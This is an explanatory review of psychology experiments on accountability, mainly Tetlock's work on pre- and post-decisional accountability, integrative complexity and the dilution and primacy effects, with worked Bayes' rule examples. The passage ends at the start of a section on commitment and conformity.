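# Accountability before and after a decision, and willingness to change one's mind

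## What it means to answer for a view before or after taking it

In psychology, accountability is the expectation that one may have to justify one's beliefs or actions to others. A loan officer who thinks a supervisor may ask about an approval is accountable in this sense, and so is a commentator who expects readers to bring up last year's prediction. Psychologists have run laboratory experiments on accountability since the 1970s, and Philip Tetlock, a professor of psychology and political science at the University of Pennsylvania, ran many of the early ones. The best-known result is that people who expect to justify a view they have not yet taken, to an audience whose opinion they cannot guess, tend to think more self-critically, while people who must justify a stand they have already taken mostly look for reasons why they were right. This difference matters to anyone deciding when to publish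 a position, a prediction or a strategy, including AI safety organizations, which publish all three. However, much of the evidence is only about how self-critically people think, not whether they change their minds.

The definition of accountability that psychologists quote most often comes from a 1999 review by Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock, and it requires that people expect to have to justify themselves. Sluga notes in *Hour of Judgment*, a doctoral dissertation on accountability from Erasmus University Rotterdam, that some researchers drop this requirement. They consider a person accountable if somebody will evaluate what the person did and reward or punish it. A trader whose bonus depends on the year's profit, and who never has to explain a trade, is accountable under this broader definition but not under Lerner and Tetlock's. The experiments behind Tetlock's finding use the narrower definition,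 since participants expect to explain themselves to somebody.

Under process accountability, the audience evaluates how a person reached a judgment, such as whether a loan officer checked the applicant's income and debts. Under outcome accountability, the audience evaluates how the judgment turned out, such as whether the borrower repaid the loan.

### The social contingency model

Tetlock's explanation of these effects, first set out in a 1985 book chapter, is called the social contingency model. Psych Safety's *Accountability*, a summary of the chapter, says the model views the person as a politician, someone who wants to keep the approval and respect of the people they must answer to. Earlier research on judgment had mostly treated the decision-maker as a lone processor of information. The model also assumes that people are "cognitive misers", who prefer to settle a question with a simple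 rule of thumb if one will do. Sluga counts five motives in a later version of the model, including a wish for autonomy, but the wishes for approval and to save effort explain most of these effects.

How people respond to having to answer for a view depends on whether they know the audience's view and whether they have already committed themselves. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger tested this model experimentally in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (1989) and describe three ways of coping.

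People who know their audience's view and have not yet committed themselves can simply adopt it. Such conformity wins approval and spares them the work of weighing pros and cons. Sluga gives the example of a manager who has to answer to her own staff for the ratings she gives them. She knows which ratings they would like, and her ratings drift upward. Conformity doesn't necessarily change what a person believes. In January 2017 Tetlock told the journalist Julie Beck, in *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*, that some people shift to the audience's view and snap back, like an elastic band, once the audience has gone. Others shift without noticing.

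People who want approval but don't know their audience's view can't simply copy it. They have to prepare for objections from any side, and the natural way to do that is to think of the objections first, which Tetlock calls pre-emptive self-criticism. This takes effort, and Tetlock and colleagues recognized that people can take the easier option of drifting to the middle of the scale, where no audience will disagree very sharply. A moderate opinion is therefore poor evidence of self-criticism, and researchers have to look at people's reasoning as well as their answers to know whether they were self-critical.

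Once people have committed to a view, shifting toward the audience's view makes them look as if they lack the courage of their convictions, and dwelling on objections makes their own view harder to defend. So they put most of their mental effort into finding reasons why they were right, which is called defensive bolstering. It can stem from private discomfort at holding thoughts that clash with what one has said or done (cognitive dissonance) and from the wish to look competent in public. Tetlock told Beck that people who answer for something they cannot undo become more extreme and more rigid.

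People can also mix these strategies. When they don't know an audience's views, they may guess at them, lean that way, and still think hard about objections. Outside the laboratory, the mixture is hard to interpret, partly because each strategy can be described favorably or unfavorably. Tetlock pointed out to Beck that people may call a politician who bolsters either principled or rigid, and one who voices doubts either thoughtful or a flip-flopper.

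Sluga remarks that the model's practical advice is unlikely to surprise an experienced manager. *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias*, a study in which neither process nor outcome accountability improved people's moral judgments, goes further and calls a convincing theory of how accountability reduces bias "elusive". That complaint has some force, because the model explains how people cope with having to answer for themselves but is much less specific about whether a given way of coping makes judgment more accurate.

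### Three meanings of "before" and "after"

Sluga, following the model, splits a decision into three stages. For example, a loan officer weighs an application, approves or refuses it, and then keeps hearing about the borrower but cannot reverse the decision. An experimenter or employer can introduce accountability at any of these stages, and the words "before" and "after" have referred to at least three different arrangements.

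"Before" and "after" sometimes refer to the evidence. A person may learn before reading it that someone will ask for their reasons, or may learn this after reading it but before deciding. Tetlock and Kim (1987), in *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task*, showed participants how real people had answered 16 items of a personality questionnaire and asked them to predict the same people's answers to 16 more. Some participants learned before seeing the first set of answers that they would have to justify their responses, some learned it afterwards, and the rest stayed anonymous. Only the early notice improved the predictions. A plausible reason is that the participants who learned afterwards had already formed an impression by then, even though they had not shared it with anyone.

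In other experiments, everyone who is accountable is told so early, and "before" and "after" refer to when people think relative to when they take a stand. Tetlock and colleagues designed their 1989 experiment this way. All the accountable participants knew from the start that they would have to defend their opinions to somebody, but some wrote down their thoughts before marking those opinions on a scale and others wrote them down afterwards. Those who wrote afterwards had the same warning as the others, but they committed to their opinions before they had the chance to set out their thinking.

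People sometimes learn that they must justify a decision only after they have made it. For example, a supervisor might ask a loan officer to justify a loan only after the officer has approved it and the borrower has begun to miss payments. The officer had no particular reason to prepare for questions before approving the loan, and can't change the decision now.

Pre-decisional accountability means knowing, before taking a stand, that one will have to justify it. Post-decisional accountability means having to justify a stand or decision already taken. The same person or organization can face both. For example, a think tank has pre-decisional accountability in January if it knows then that critics will question the position it will publish on a bill in March. It has post-decisional accountability in April, when it drafts its replies. If Tetlock's model is right, expecting criticism in January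 does its staff little good unless they also think hard about the position before March.

Tetlock told Beck that "most forms of accountability do not have beneficial effects on judgment and choice." In the exceptions, which he called "quite specialized, carefully crafted", people answer to an audience they respect but whose views they do not know, and they feel no pressure to defend what they have said or done before. In Conversations with Tyler's *Philip E. Tetlock on Forecasting and Foraging as a Fox* (2020), he said that in most organizations the rational response to accountability is some mixture of shifting toward the views of important people, evasion and procrastination. This is an experienced researcher's opinion about organizations, not a finding from the laboratory experiments, and Tetlock had himself warned Beck of a "big gap" between the laboratory and the world.

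### How researchers score self-critical thinking

Experimenters cannot observe self-criticism directly, so Tetlock and colleagues had participants write down their thoughts. Trained coders then scored the text for integrative complexity on a scale from 1 to 7. The score depends on how many sides of an issue the text recognizes (differentiation) and how well it connects them (integration). Tetlock and colleagues illustrate the scale with participants' answers about capital punishment.

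Everything in one answer that scored 1 followed from a single consideration. Its writer called the practice barbaric, said that a civilized society does not kill its citizens to avenge crimes, however evil, and claimed not to understand why some people find this hard to see.

One respondent, whose answer scored 3, was "of two minds" about the death penalty. The respondent thought some crimes were so disgusting that they called for it, but also that courts make mistakes and might execute an innocent person. The answer didn't connect these two considerations.

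An answer that scored 5 connected the two sides by setting conditions. Its writer could see why people disagree about the death penalty, since victims want revenge and criminals want leniency, and thought leniency justified in some circumstances. On balance the writer supported the death penalty, but only where there is no doubt about guilt and the crime is especially vicious.

Even numbers mark the transitions between these levels. No participant in the 1989 experiment earned a 7, which requires a grasp of complex trade-offs between values or of complicated relations between ways of looking at the world. The coders agreed well (their scores correlated at 0.87), and where they differed, the researchers used the score from the coder who did not know the hypotheses or which condition a text came from.

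The scale measures structure, so the side a person takes doesn't affect the score. Someone who wrote that murderers deserve to die and that there is nothing to discuss would score 1, just like the writer who found executions barbaric. Because the scale measures text, researchers can apply it to speeches as well as private notes. Tetlock used it in an early study of how presidents' statements change once they take office. Words such as "however" and "although" tend to go with higher scores, and "moreover" with lower ones. A practised speaker can say "however" many times without having doubted anything, which is one reason to trust scores from private notes more than scores from speeches.

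### Why complex thinking is not the same as updating

Updating means changing one's probability for a claim in response to evidence. Unlike complexity, it has a right answer, at least when one knows how strong the evidence is. Take someone who gives a claim a 70% chance of being true. The odds in its favour are 70 to 30, or 7 to 3. Now a study comes out with a result that is twice as likely if the claim is false as if it is true. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, one multiplies the odds by the ratio of those two likelihoods, which here is one half:

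7/3 × 1/2 = 7/6

Odds of 7 to 6 correspond to a probability of 7/13, or about 54%, so the belief should fall by roughly 16 percentage points from 70%. Someone who stops at 65% has made about a third of the warranted change, but may sincerely report having taken the study into account. Someone who drops to 30% has also made an updating error, by overreacting.

A complexity score does not measure any of this. One reader might write a careful paragraph on when the study's method can be trusted, score 5, and stay at 70%, while another might write that the study is sound and settles the matter for now, score 1, and move to 54%. A changed statement does not prove that someone has updated, either. An employee who hears that the boss doubts the claim might give the right number, 54%, without reading the study, and then return to 70% once the boss is gone.

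Tetlock and Boettger (1989) found in *Accountability* that more complex thinking can go with worse judgment. They asked 160 undergraduates to predict, among other things, the grade point average of a student called Robert. Some learned only how many hours a week Robert studied (3 or 31). Others also read facts that a separate group of students had rated as useless for predicting grades, such as that he played tennis or racquetball a few times a month and had never dated anyone for longer than two months. All were explicitly allowed to ignore the information and predict the average of about 3.0. To make half the participants accountable, Tetlock and Boettger told them, before they read anything, that researchers would interview them about how they formed their impressions.

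Given only the study hours, accountable and anonymous participants made almost equally bold predictions, on average 0.62 and 0.58 of a grade point away from 3.0. When the useless facts were added, the average distance fell to 0.32 for anonymous participants and 0.11 for accountable ones, so Robert's study habits barely affected the accountable participants' predictions. Yet the accountable participants wrote more complex notes about him (2.10 versus 1.50). One participant decided that Robert's cheerfulness suggested he was superficial and would get worse grades.

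Caution alone cannot explain this. When the extra facts were relevant and agreed with the study hours, accountable participants made more extreme predictions than anonymous ones (0.78 against 0.67). When relevant facts pointed the other way, accountable participants' predictions were closer to the average (0.075 against 0.175). They gave more weight to whatever they had read, whether or not it was useful. More complex thinking seems to have been part of the reason, though the statistical support for that link was moderate. Among participants who read the useless facts, those with more complex notes tended to make less extreme predictions (a correlation of −0.46).

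## The 1989 experiment on thinking before and after taking a stand

In a 1983 experiment that Tetlock and Boettger summarize, people thought in more complex ways when they expected to justify their views to an audience whose opinions they didn't know. In the 1989 experiment, Tetlock and colleagues compared this situation with one in which people know the audience's opinions and one in which they have already taken a stand. Tetlock's best-known finding relies heavily on this comparison.

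### How the experiment worked

The researchers randomly assigned 325 people to eight conditions of roughly 40 each. Everyone gave opinions on affirmative action quotas, introducing tuition at the University of California, a nuclear freeze and capital punishment. The freeze would have required the United States and the Soviet Union to stop making and deploying new nuclear weapons. The university then charged fees for services such as student health but no tuition, so introducing tuition would have substantially increased what students paid.

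The experimenters promised some participants that nobody could trace their answers and that researchers at another institution would analyze them. The rest expected to explain and justify their opinions to another participant in a recorded discussion. One of these groups learned nothing about that person's views. Another expected a consistently liberal partner who supported affirmative action and the freeze and opposed capital punishment and tuition. The last group expected a conservative partner who took the opposite side on all four issues.

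Within each of these groups, some participants wrote down their thoughts before giving their opinions and others did so afterwards. They had five minutes to list all their thoughts and feelings about each issue. They gave their opinions by rating the policy on three seven-point scales: unfair to fair, foolish to wise, and bad to good.

Accountable participants knew that their discussion partner would see these ratings, but the experimenters told them that their written thoughts were confidential and had them label the pages with a number instead of a name. This strengthens the design because participants who believed the promise had little reason to write notes that would impress anyone. They could still use the notes to rehearse what they would say, so the notes may show how people prepared for an argument and leave out some of what crossed their minds.

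### Complexity before and after the stand

The table gives the average integrative complexity of the thoughts, on the scale from 1 to 7, across the four issues.

| Audience | Thoughts written before giving an opinion | Thoughts written after giving an opinion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

An unknown audience raised complexity from 1.56 to 2.05 when people wrote before taking a stand and lowered it from 1.64 to 1.39 when they wrote afterwards. The rise was statistically significant on three of the four issues, with a weaker trend in the same direction on the fourth, tuition.

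These differences are large compared with how much people in the same condition differed from one another, though they look small on a seven-point scale. The test statistics that Tetlock and colleagues report imply a rise of about 0.9 standard deviations and a fall of about 0.75.

One sentence in the paper reverses the table's means for participants with no audience, giving 1.64 for those who wrote first and 1.56 for those who wrote afterwards. The table is almost certainly right, because the paper elsewhere gives 1.64 as the mean for unaccountable participants who wrote afterwards, and the overall averages it reports for the two orders (1.75 and 1.45) fit the table better. The error matters because reversing the means would reduce the rise to 0.41 and the fall to 0.17.

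Before people took a stand, a known audience made much less difference than an unknown one. Complexity was 0.10 higher with a liberal audience than with none and 0.20 higher with a conservative one, and both groups scored significantly below the group with an unknown audience. After a stand, complexity fell by 0.32 with a liberal audience and by 0.17 with a conservative one. The evidence for the 0.17 drop is weak. Tetlock and colleagues report a p-value of 0.05, but their test statistic corresponds to about 0.10 in an ordinary two-tailed test, so they seem to have tested only for a difference in the direction they predicted.

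The researchers also measured how one-sided people's thoughts were. Two judges labelled each thought liberal, conservative or neutral, and the researchers calculated what share of a person's thoughts fell on the more common side. Someone who listed three reasons for the death penalty and one against would score 0.75, and someone who listed only reasons in favor would score 1. Before people took a stand, the average was 0.75 with an unknown audience and 0.82 with none, which fits the complexity scores. But it was just as low, at 0.74, with a conservative audience. After people took a stand, only the liberal audience made thoughts clearly more one-sided than no audience did (0.92 against 0.86), and that difference was borderline. So the evidence that accountability causes defensive bolstering is weaker on this measure than on complexity.

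People seem to have bolstered their opinions more by adding reasons for their own side than by dropping objections to it. Most participants leaned liberal, and those who listed their thoughts after giving their opinions averaged 2.16 liberal thoughts per issue, compared with 1.72 for those who listed them before. They also listed slightly fewer conservative thoughts (0.67 compared with 0.77), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

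Personality explained little of this. More dogmatic participants wrote slightly less complex thoughts overall, but contrary to the researchers' expectation, they were no more defensive than others after taking a stand. Tetlock and colleagues describe socially anxious people as more self-critical before taking a stand, when they didn't know the audience's views, and more defensive afterward, when they faced a conservative. That description implies correlations with complexity of opposite signs, but both are printed as negative (−0.38 and −0.46). If the description is right, at least one must be a misprint, so I would put little weight on this finding.

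### Commitment without an audience

The social contingency model predicted that cognitive dissonance would simplify people's thinking after they took a stand, even when nobody would ask about it, and that accountability would simplify it further. The experiment did not support the first part. Among participants with no audience, those who wrote after giving their opinions scored 1.64 and those who wrote before scored 1.56, not a meaningful difference. Thinking became simpler only when people had taken a stand and expected to defend it.

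Tetlock and colleagues suggest two reasons why the audience might be necessary. Expecting a discussion may make people more aware of themselves, and so more bothered by thoughts that conflict with their stated opinion. Or they may be collecting arguments that will make them look sensible. The researchers regard these explanations as compatible, and the experiment can't distinguish between them.

The private commitment in this experiment was very light, since participants had rated some policies anonymously only minutes earlier. The results therefore don't show that private commitments are harmless. A scientist who has privately believed a theory for ten years, and planned a career around it, has much more to lose by doubting it.

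Private commitment may also have affected the thoughts people listed. Unaccountable participants who gave their opinions first listed 2.26 liberal thoughts per issue, compared with 1.75 for those who listed their thoughts first. The number of conservative thoughts hardly differed (0.71 against 0.78). Tetlock and colleagues don't test the difference in liberal thoughts separately, but it is slightly larger than the average difference across all audience conditions. So after committing privately, people may have added reasons supporting their views without becoming less likely to mention the other side.

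It is also unclear what the accountable participants were reacting to. They expected to justify their opinions, but they also knew that their partner would see their ratings. Neither was true for the participants with no audience. Taking a public stance might have an effect even when nobody will ask about it, but the experiment had no condition to test this.

### Moving toward a known audience

People who knew their audience's views moved toward those views, but only if they wrote down their thoughts before giving their opinions. On a scale from 1 to 7 where higher numbers are more liberal, the average opinion among people who wrote their thoughts first was 4.80 with no audience, 5.49 with a liberal audience and 4.37 with a conservative one. Among people who gave their opinions first, the averages were 4.64, 4.71 and 4.67, and the differences were not significant.

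This surprised the researchers, who had thought of conformity as a mental shortcut that should work at least as well for people who answer straight away. Instead, people seem to have needed time to think before they conformed. Their private notes also shifted toward the audience's views. With a liberal audience, people who wrote first listed more liberal thoughts than people with no audience (2.00 against 1.75 per issue) and fewer conservative ones (0.49 against 0.78). When Tetlock and colleagues adjusted for the numbers of liberal and conservative thoughts, the audience's effect on opinions shrank but did not disappear.

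Tetlock and colleagues interpret this as people trying to understand the other person's politics and then adopting some of it into their own view. That reading is fairly charitable, since people could also have spent the time looking for reasons to say what their partner wanted to hear, and the notes would look much the same. Under either reading, people who had time to think before taking a stand were more self-critical when they didn't know what the audience thought and agreed with the audience more when they did, so the time did not protect them from conformity.

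### What the scores can support

Even the accountable participants who wrote down their thoughts after giving their opinions had been warned early that they would face questions. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about people who take a stand expecting no questions and then have to answer some. It does suggest that an early warning isn't enough on its own, because the warned participants who gave their opinions first still wrote simpler thoughts than people with no audience.

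Even the most self-critical group averaged only 2.05, well below 3, the score for an answer that recognizes two sides without connecting them. If every answer had scored either 1 or 3, the group averages would mean that about half of the answers written for an unknown audience before a stand recognized two sides, compared with 28% of those written for no audience. After a stand, the share would be about 20% with an unknown audience and 32% with none. The real scores varied more, but at this end of the scale they depend mostly on whether people mention another side at all. *Individual Mental Abilities vs. the World's Problems* (2018), an article on open-minded thinking, similarly says that in research with the scale generally, recognizing several views accounts for much of its correlation with other measures, and connecting them is harder to score.

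Mentioning another side has some value, but it doesn't guarantee better judgment. Tetlock and Boettger's participants wrote more complex notes when they were accountable, but they also gave more weight to useless facts. Some evidence from forecasting points the other way. According to *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), earlier comparisons of forecasters' written reasons found that a computer-scored measure related to integrative complexity was one of the strongest predictors of accuracy. But this is a correlation between forecasters. Those who write this way may know more, and making other people write like them wouldn't necessarily improve those people's accuracy.

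The participants' politics also affected the results. They listed 2.7 times as many liberal thoughts as conservative ones, and the conservative thoughts often qualified a liberal argument, which by definition raises the complexity score. This may be why a conservative audience made people's thoughts look more balanced before they took a stand. Tetlock and colleagues also think the liberal atmosphere made people less willing to move toward a conservative partner, and people did shift less toward a conservative partner (0.43 points) than toward a liberal one (0.69). In a mostly conservative group, the results for the two known audiences might well be reversed. The results for the unknown audience depend less on which side is in the majority.

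One of the two people who scored the thoughts for complexity knew the hypotheses. This is a minor problem, because every final score was one that the other coder, who did not know them, had given. Neither of the judges who labelled thoughts as liberal or conservative knew the hypotheses, and the one-sidedness measure based on their labels correlated strongly and negatively with complexity (−0.80).

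More seriously, the rise in complexity may not recur with other people and issues. An undergraduate thesis, *The Effect of Accountability on Dialectical and Elaborative Complexity* (Ploger, 2018), tested for it with 185 students. They gave their views on abortion, immigration, climate change and gun ownership, either anonymously or expecting to explain them to someone whose views they didn't know. Accountable students did not write significantly more complex answers (p = 0.324). A sample of that size would very probably have revealed an effect as large as the one in 1989, so any effect in this setting was probably smaller.

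Ploger also found that accountable students were more likely to drop out, which makes the comparison harder to interpret because the students who stayed may have differed from those who left. In the 1989 experiment, accountable participants rated their nervousness at 4.30 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.11 for unaccountable participants, but they also said they had more fun. Outside a laboratory, people who feel nervous about defending a view can often avoid giving one.

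The experiment can tell us little about whether people change their minds, mainly because participants received no new evidence about the policies that would give them a reason to. They also rated each policy only once, so there is no earlier opinion to compare with a later one, and only groups can be compared. People who wrote their thoughts first for an unknown audience had the most complex thoughts, but their average opinion was 4.68, almost the same as the 4.80 of people with no audience. The averages could hide individuals moving in opposite directions, but there is no sign that the extra self-criticism led the group as a whole to a different view.

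Even a clear shift in opinion would not have shown that people were updating well, because there is no agreed answer to whether capital punishment is fair. To measure updating, the researchers would have needed a factual claim, such as that the death penalty reduces the murder rate. Participants could have estimated the probability that the claim was true, read a study whose strength as evidence was known, and estimated it again. The researchers could then have compared each person's change with the one Bayes' rule requires.

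## Experiments on when people learn they must justify a judgment

Participants in the policy-issues experiment drew on opinions they already held. In several other experiments in the 1980s, Tetlock and colleagues gave people evidence about a case or a person and asked for a judgment based on it. The researchers could therefore tell some participants before they saw the evidence, and others only afterwards, that they would have to justify their judgments.

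### Notice before and after the evidence

Tetlock's *Accountability and the Perseverance of First Impressions* (1983) used a murder trial to study the primacy effect, a tendency to give too much weight to whatever one learns first. Researchers can detect this effect by giving people the same evidence in different orders. If people who read the prosecution's evidence first are surer of guilt than people who read the defense's first, the order has influenced them, even though it is irrelevant to whether the defendant is guilty.

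Bayes' rule shows why this is a mistake. Suppose a juror starts with even odds of guilt. The prosecution's evidence is four times as likely if the defendant is guilty as if the defendant is innocent, and the defense's evidence is half as likely. If the two sets of evidence are independent, the odds of guilt come to the same figure in either order:

1 × 4 × 1/2 = 1 × 1/2 × 4 = 2

Odds of 2 to 1 correspond to a probability of about 67%. A juror who would reach 80% in one order and 55% in the other must be wrong in at least one of them.

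Participants who knew before reading the evidence that they would have to justify their judgment showed no primacy effect, while those who learned afterwards still gave undue weight to what they had read first. Tetlock and Boettger report that participants told beforehand also remembered the evidence better. According to Psych Safety's summary of Tetlock's 1985 chapter, accountability reduced the influence of people's existing theories on how they read the evidence, but only if they knew about it beforehand.

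Tetlock and Kim found that telling participants early that they would have to justify their judgments improved their predictions and brought their confidence closer to how often they were right. In their statistical analysis, more complex thinking seemed to explain part of both improvements.

The gain in accuracy is the more impressive of the two, because caution alone wouldn't help anyone guess which answer a stranger gave. Someone who feels 90% sure of each prediction but is right 60% of the time can fix the mismatch just by claiming less confidence.

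In an experiment on clinical prediction with 112 people, Ruscio (2000) found that accountability improved participants' use of confidence ratings under some conditions but was unrelated to their accuracy. How much they enjoyed effortful thinking was related to accuracy. The gain in accuracy that Tetlock and Kim found may therefore not extend to other kinds of prediction.

Late notice did not help in the trial and personality experiments, but this does not show that it made people defensive. Defensiveness would have led people with late notice to do worse than anonymous people, for example by giving more weight to the evidence they read first. The participants also had little to defend, so the warning more likely came too late to change how carefully they had read the evidence.

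If this is right, late notice might still help people who can go back to the evidence. For example, a committee that learns on Friday that it must explain a decision it made on Monday can reread the files over the weekend. Late notice would be less useful to a juror who has heard the testimony only once.

### Changing what people think or what they say

Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, writing about intelligence analysts for the National Academies in 2011, noted that accountability can influence either what analysts say they think or how they think. In Tetlock's other 1983 study, *Accountability and Complexity of Thought*, not knowing the audience's views led people to think in more complex ways. People who knew those views moved toward them, but it is unclear whether their opinions changed or only their answers. The study also can't show whether early notice matters, because all the accountable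 participants had it.

By the time they answer, people given early notice and people given late notice all know that they will have to justify themselves. If accountability affected only what people were willing to say, the two groups should answer alike, but in the trial and personality experiments they did not. Early notice seems to have changed how people took in the evidence. In the trial study, people with early notice also remembered the testimony better, which a wish to sound sensible wouldn't by itself explain. This evidence isn't conclusive, because people with late notice also had less time to think about having to explain themselves.

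### Guessing an author's attitude from an assigned essay

Edward Jones and Victor Harris showed in 1967 that people tend to believe an author means what an essay says even when the author could not choose which side to argue. According to a Macmillan textbook, participants who read an essay in favor of Fidel Castro thought its writer relatively favorable to Castro, although they knew the position had been assigned. Psychologists call this overattribution because people attribute behavior to someone's character or attitudes when the situation could explain it.

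Tetlock (1985) found that readers who had to justify their judgments made this mistake less often and gave more weight to the pressure on the writer. In *Judgeability Concerns*, Corneille, Leyens and colleagues (1999) found that accountability reduces the mistake only under some conditions, and that part of the improvement can come from people declining to answer.

In their first experiment, 80 students in Belgium learned that someone had been required to write an essay against euthanasia or against closing British coal mines. The students never saw the essay, so they had almost no evidence of the writer's real attitude. The researchers told them to circle 7, the midpoint of a 13-point scale, if they couldn't judge it. Half of the students knew from the start that they would have to explain their answers to a research director in a recorded interview.

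The researchers also varied the background story. Earlier tests had shown that people explain views on euthanasia by personality and views on mine closures by social background. Some students read a story that matched the topic, such as a personality researcher asking for the essay on euthanasia, and others read one that didn't. When the story matched, anonymous students guessed that the author was really opposed (an average of 3.45, where 1 means totally against), while accountable students answered much closer to the midpoint (5.45). When it didn't match, the averages were nearly equal, at 5.65 and 5.75.

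Most of the difference in the matched versions came from students who declined to judge, who made up 10% of the anonymous group and 55% of the accountable group. The published averages and percentages imply that the students who did guess averaged about 3.1 if anonymous and 3.6 if accountable. The accountable average is based on only nine people, but it suggests that accountability did little to moderate the guesses of those who still made one.

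Corneille and colleagues conclude that people control whether they express an impression, and express one only when they feel entitled to judge. Students who gave the same answer, 7, could have had different reasons. One may still have suspected that the author opposed euthanasia but thought the suspicion too weak to defend. Another may have realized that there was no basis for a guess, which would be a real improvement in thinking.

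Another of their experiments gave 40 students an actual essay against euthanasia. Some learned that the author had written it for a psychology seminar and had to include defense mechanisms such as denial. Others learned that it came from a linguistics seminar and had to include figures of speech such as metaphor. In both versions the author had to argue against euthanasia.

With the linguistics story, accountable students thought the author was less strongly opposed than anonymous students did (3.9 against 2.7, on a scale where 1 means completely against and 9 not at all against), though even 3.9 is on the opposed side of the scale. With the psychology story, accountability made no significant difference (2.1 against 2.4). The psychology seminar apparently made the essay seem like good evidence of the author's views, and thinking harder didn't correct that impression. Each condition had only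 ten students, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

### Giving weight to irrelevant facts

Tetlock and Boettger designed their study of student grades to find a case in which accountability would do harm. They expected it to worsen the dilution effect, in which useless information weakens the influence of useful information on a judgment. The same 160 students who predicted Robert's grades apparently also judged David, a psychotherapy patient. They rated how likely David was to be a child abuser on a scale from 1 to 11, where 6 meant no more or less likely than anyone else.

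Some students read only two relevant facts. In one version David had violent sexual fantasies and a serious drinking problem, and in the other he wanted to adopt a second child and did volunteer work at a school. Other students also read irrelevant facts, for example that David had an IQ of 110, had hurt his back skiing and liked to tell jokes. The rest read more relevant facts, which either supported or contradicted the first two. The table gives the average distance of the ratings from the midpoint.

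| What students read about David | Anonymous | Accountable |
|---|---|---|
| Two relevant facts | 2.35 | 2.55 |
| Useless facts added | 1.45 | 0.45 |
| Supporting facts added | 2.65 | 3.65 |
| Contradicting facts added | 0.15 | 0.25 |

A useless fact is equally likely whether or not David is an abuser, so Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by 1 and the judgment should not change. But the useless facts moved anonymous students' judgments 38% of the way to the midpoint, and accountable students' judgments 82% of the way. Judgments about Robert's grades moved about 45% of the way for anonymous students and 82% for accountable ones.

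As with Robert's grades, caution alone cannot explain this pattern. When students had two relevant facts, the judgments of accountable students were no closer to the midpoint than those of anonymous students, and when they had supporting facts, accountable students' judgments were clearly further from it.

The accountable students' notes about David were just as complex when the added facts were useless as when they were relevant and contradictory, averaging 2.10 in both cases. This counts against another possibility Tetlock and Boettger considered, that accountability makes people think in complex ways only about facts worth the effort. If it did, the accountable students should have resisted the useless facts better than the anonymous students.

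In their notes, students tried hard to use everything they had read. One took Robert's short relationships as a sign of emotional instability, which would mean lower grades. Another thought that occasional sport showed high energy, which would mean higher ones. When students had only Robert's study hours to think about, accountability didn't make their notes more complex (1.35 against 1.40).

Among students who read useless facts, those with more complex notes tended to make more moderate judgments (a correlation of −0.46 in each task). Among students who read supporting facts, those with more complex notes tended to make slightly bolder judgments (correlations of 0.25 for Robert and 0.23 for David). Neither of these positive correlations was statistically significant by itself, but both differed clearly from −0.46.

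Tetlock and Boettger used a fact as useless information only if at least 80% of the people in their preliminary tests rated it as having no value. Such a fact could still make someone sound ordinary, as playing tennis now and then does, and it might be sensible to predict ordinary grades for an ordinary student. So they also asked a separate group of 40 whether the facts suggested an average student or an average risk of abuse, and most said no.

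The confidence ratings showed some signs of general caution. Accountable students were less confident than anonymous ones about both Robert (4.39 against 4.71) and David (4.42 against 4.71), though the second difference was borderline. The gap didn't clearly depend on which facts students had read. Accountability may therefore have changed how students used the evidence and also made them more cautious about their judgments.

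A narrower kind of caution is harder to rule out. Students who expected an interviewer to ask what information they had used may have wanted to be able to say they had used all of it. They could then have mentioned Robert's tennis in their notes and moderated their predictions while privately believing that only his study hours mattered. In the policy-issues experiment, the researchers promised accountable participants that their notes were confidential, but Tetlock and Boettger report no such promise for this experiment.

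Tetlock and Boettger themselves offer a related defense of the students. People rarely mention irrelevant facts in ordinary conversation, so a student could reasonably assume that the researchers had mentioned Robert's tennis for a reason. Tetlock and Boettger suggest that dilution would disappear if the extra facts were too remote for anyone to use, such as news of methane storms on Jupiter. The defense has some merit, but the researchers did tell the students that the information might not be useful. In tasks with a right answer, such as judgments about marbles drawn from a bag, dilution is plainly an error.

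All the accountable students were told early that they would have to justify their judgments, as people were in the trial and personality experiments, where it helped. In all three experiments, early notice seems to have made people use more of the evidence. This improved their judgments when they would otherwise have neglected something important, but worsened them when they should have ignored the extra evidence.

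### Which results involve revising a belief

The trial study comes closest to showing that accountability makes people more willing to revise a belief, because the later evidence contradicted what they had read first. Accountable people may have formed an early impression and then corrected it. They may equally have read everything before forming a view, and so had nothing to revise. Asking people for a probability of guilt halfway through would help to distinguish these explanations, although giving a number might commit them to it. The absence of a primacy effect also does not prove that people gave the evidence the right weight. In the example above, a juror who answered 50% whichever order the evidence came in would show no primacy effect, but the right answer was 67%.

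Tetlock and Kim measured how accurate people's predictions were and how well their confidence matched that accuracy. Both measures are arguably more useful than the complexity of people's thoughts, but neither measures a change of mind, because people didn't make a prediction, learn something new and then predict the same thing again. The 1983 study of known and unknown audiences measured only how complex people's thoughts were and which opinions they expressed.

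The essay experiments are harder to classify. Many psychologists think that readers automatically assume an author is sincere and then correct for the pressure on the author. If so, accountability may have helped people revise a belief they had held for a few seconds. But the researchers saw only the final answer, and the many midpoint answers that Corneille and colleagues recorded could reflect either a correction or a refusal to judge.

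Tetlock and Boettger's study gives the clearest standard for how far a judgment should have moved, because useless facts should not move it at all. It compares different groups of students, so it shows how strongly the added facts affected judgments, but not how any one person revised an estimate. Accountable students responded more than the others to useless facts and, when they judged David, to supporting facts as well. The larger response to supporting facts may have been an improvement, but we can't tell how large it should have been. Being willing to move in response to evidence was therefore not the same as updating well, even among people who knew early that they would have to justify their judgments and had no earlier public stance to protect.

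## Experiments on people who have already committed themselves

In most of the experiments described so far, people gave each judgment only once, so researchers could not see whether they would stick to an earlier answer. In other experiments, researchers asked people to write down a judgment and then confronted them with disagreement or new evidence. Whether commitment made people more or less accurate depended largely on whether their first judgment was right.

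### Holding out against a wrong majority

In the early 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked students which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The task was easy, but the other people in each student's group secretly worked for Asch and sometimes all gave the same wrong answer. Many students went along. Deutsch and Gerard's *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955) tested whether students would be less likely to go along if they had first written down what they saw.

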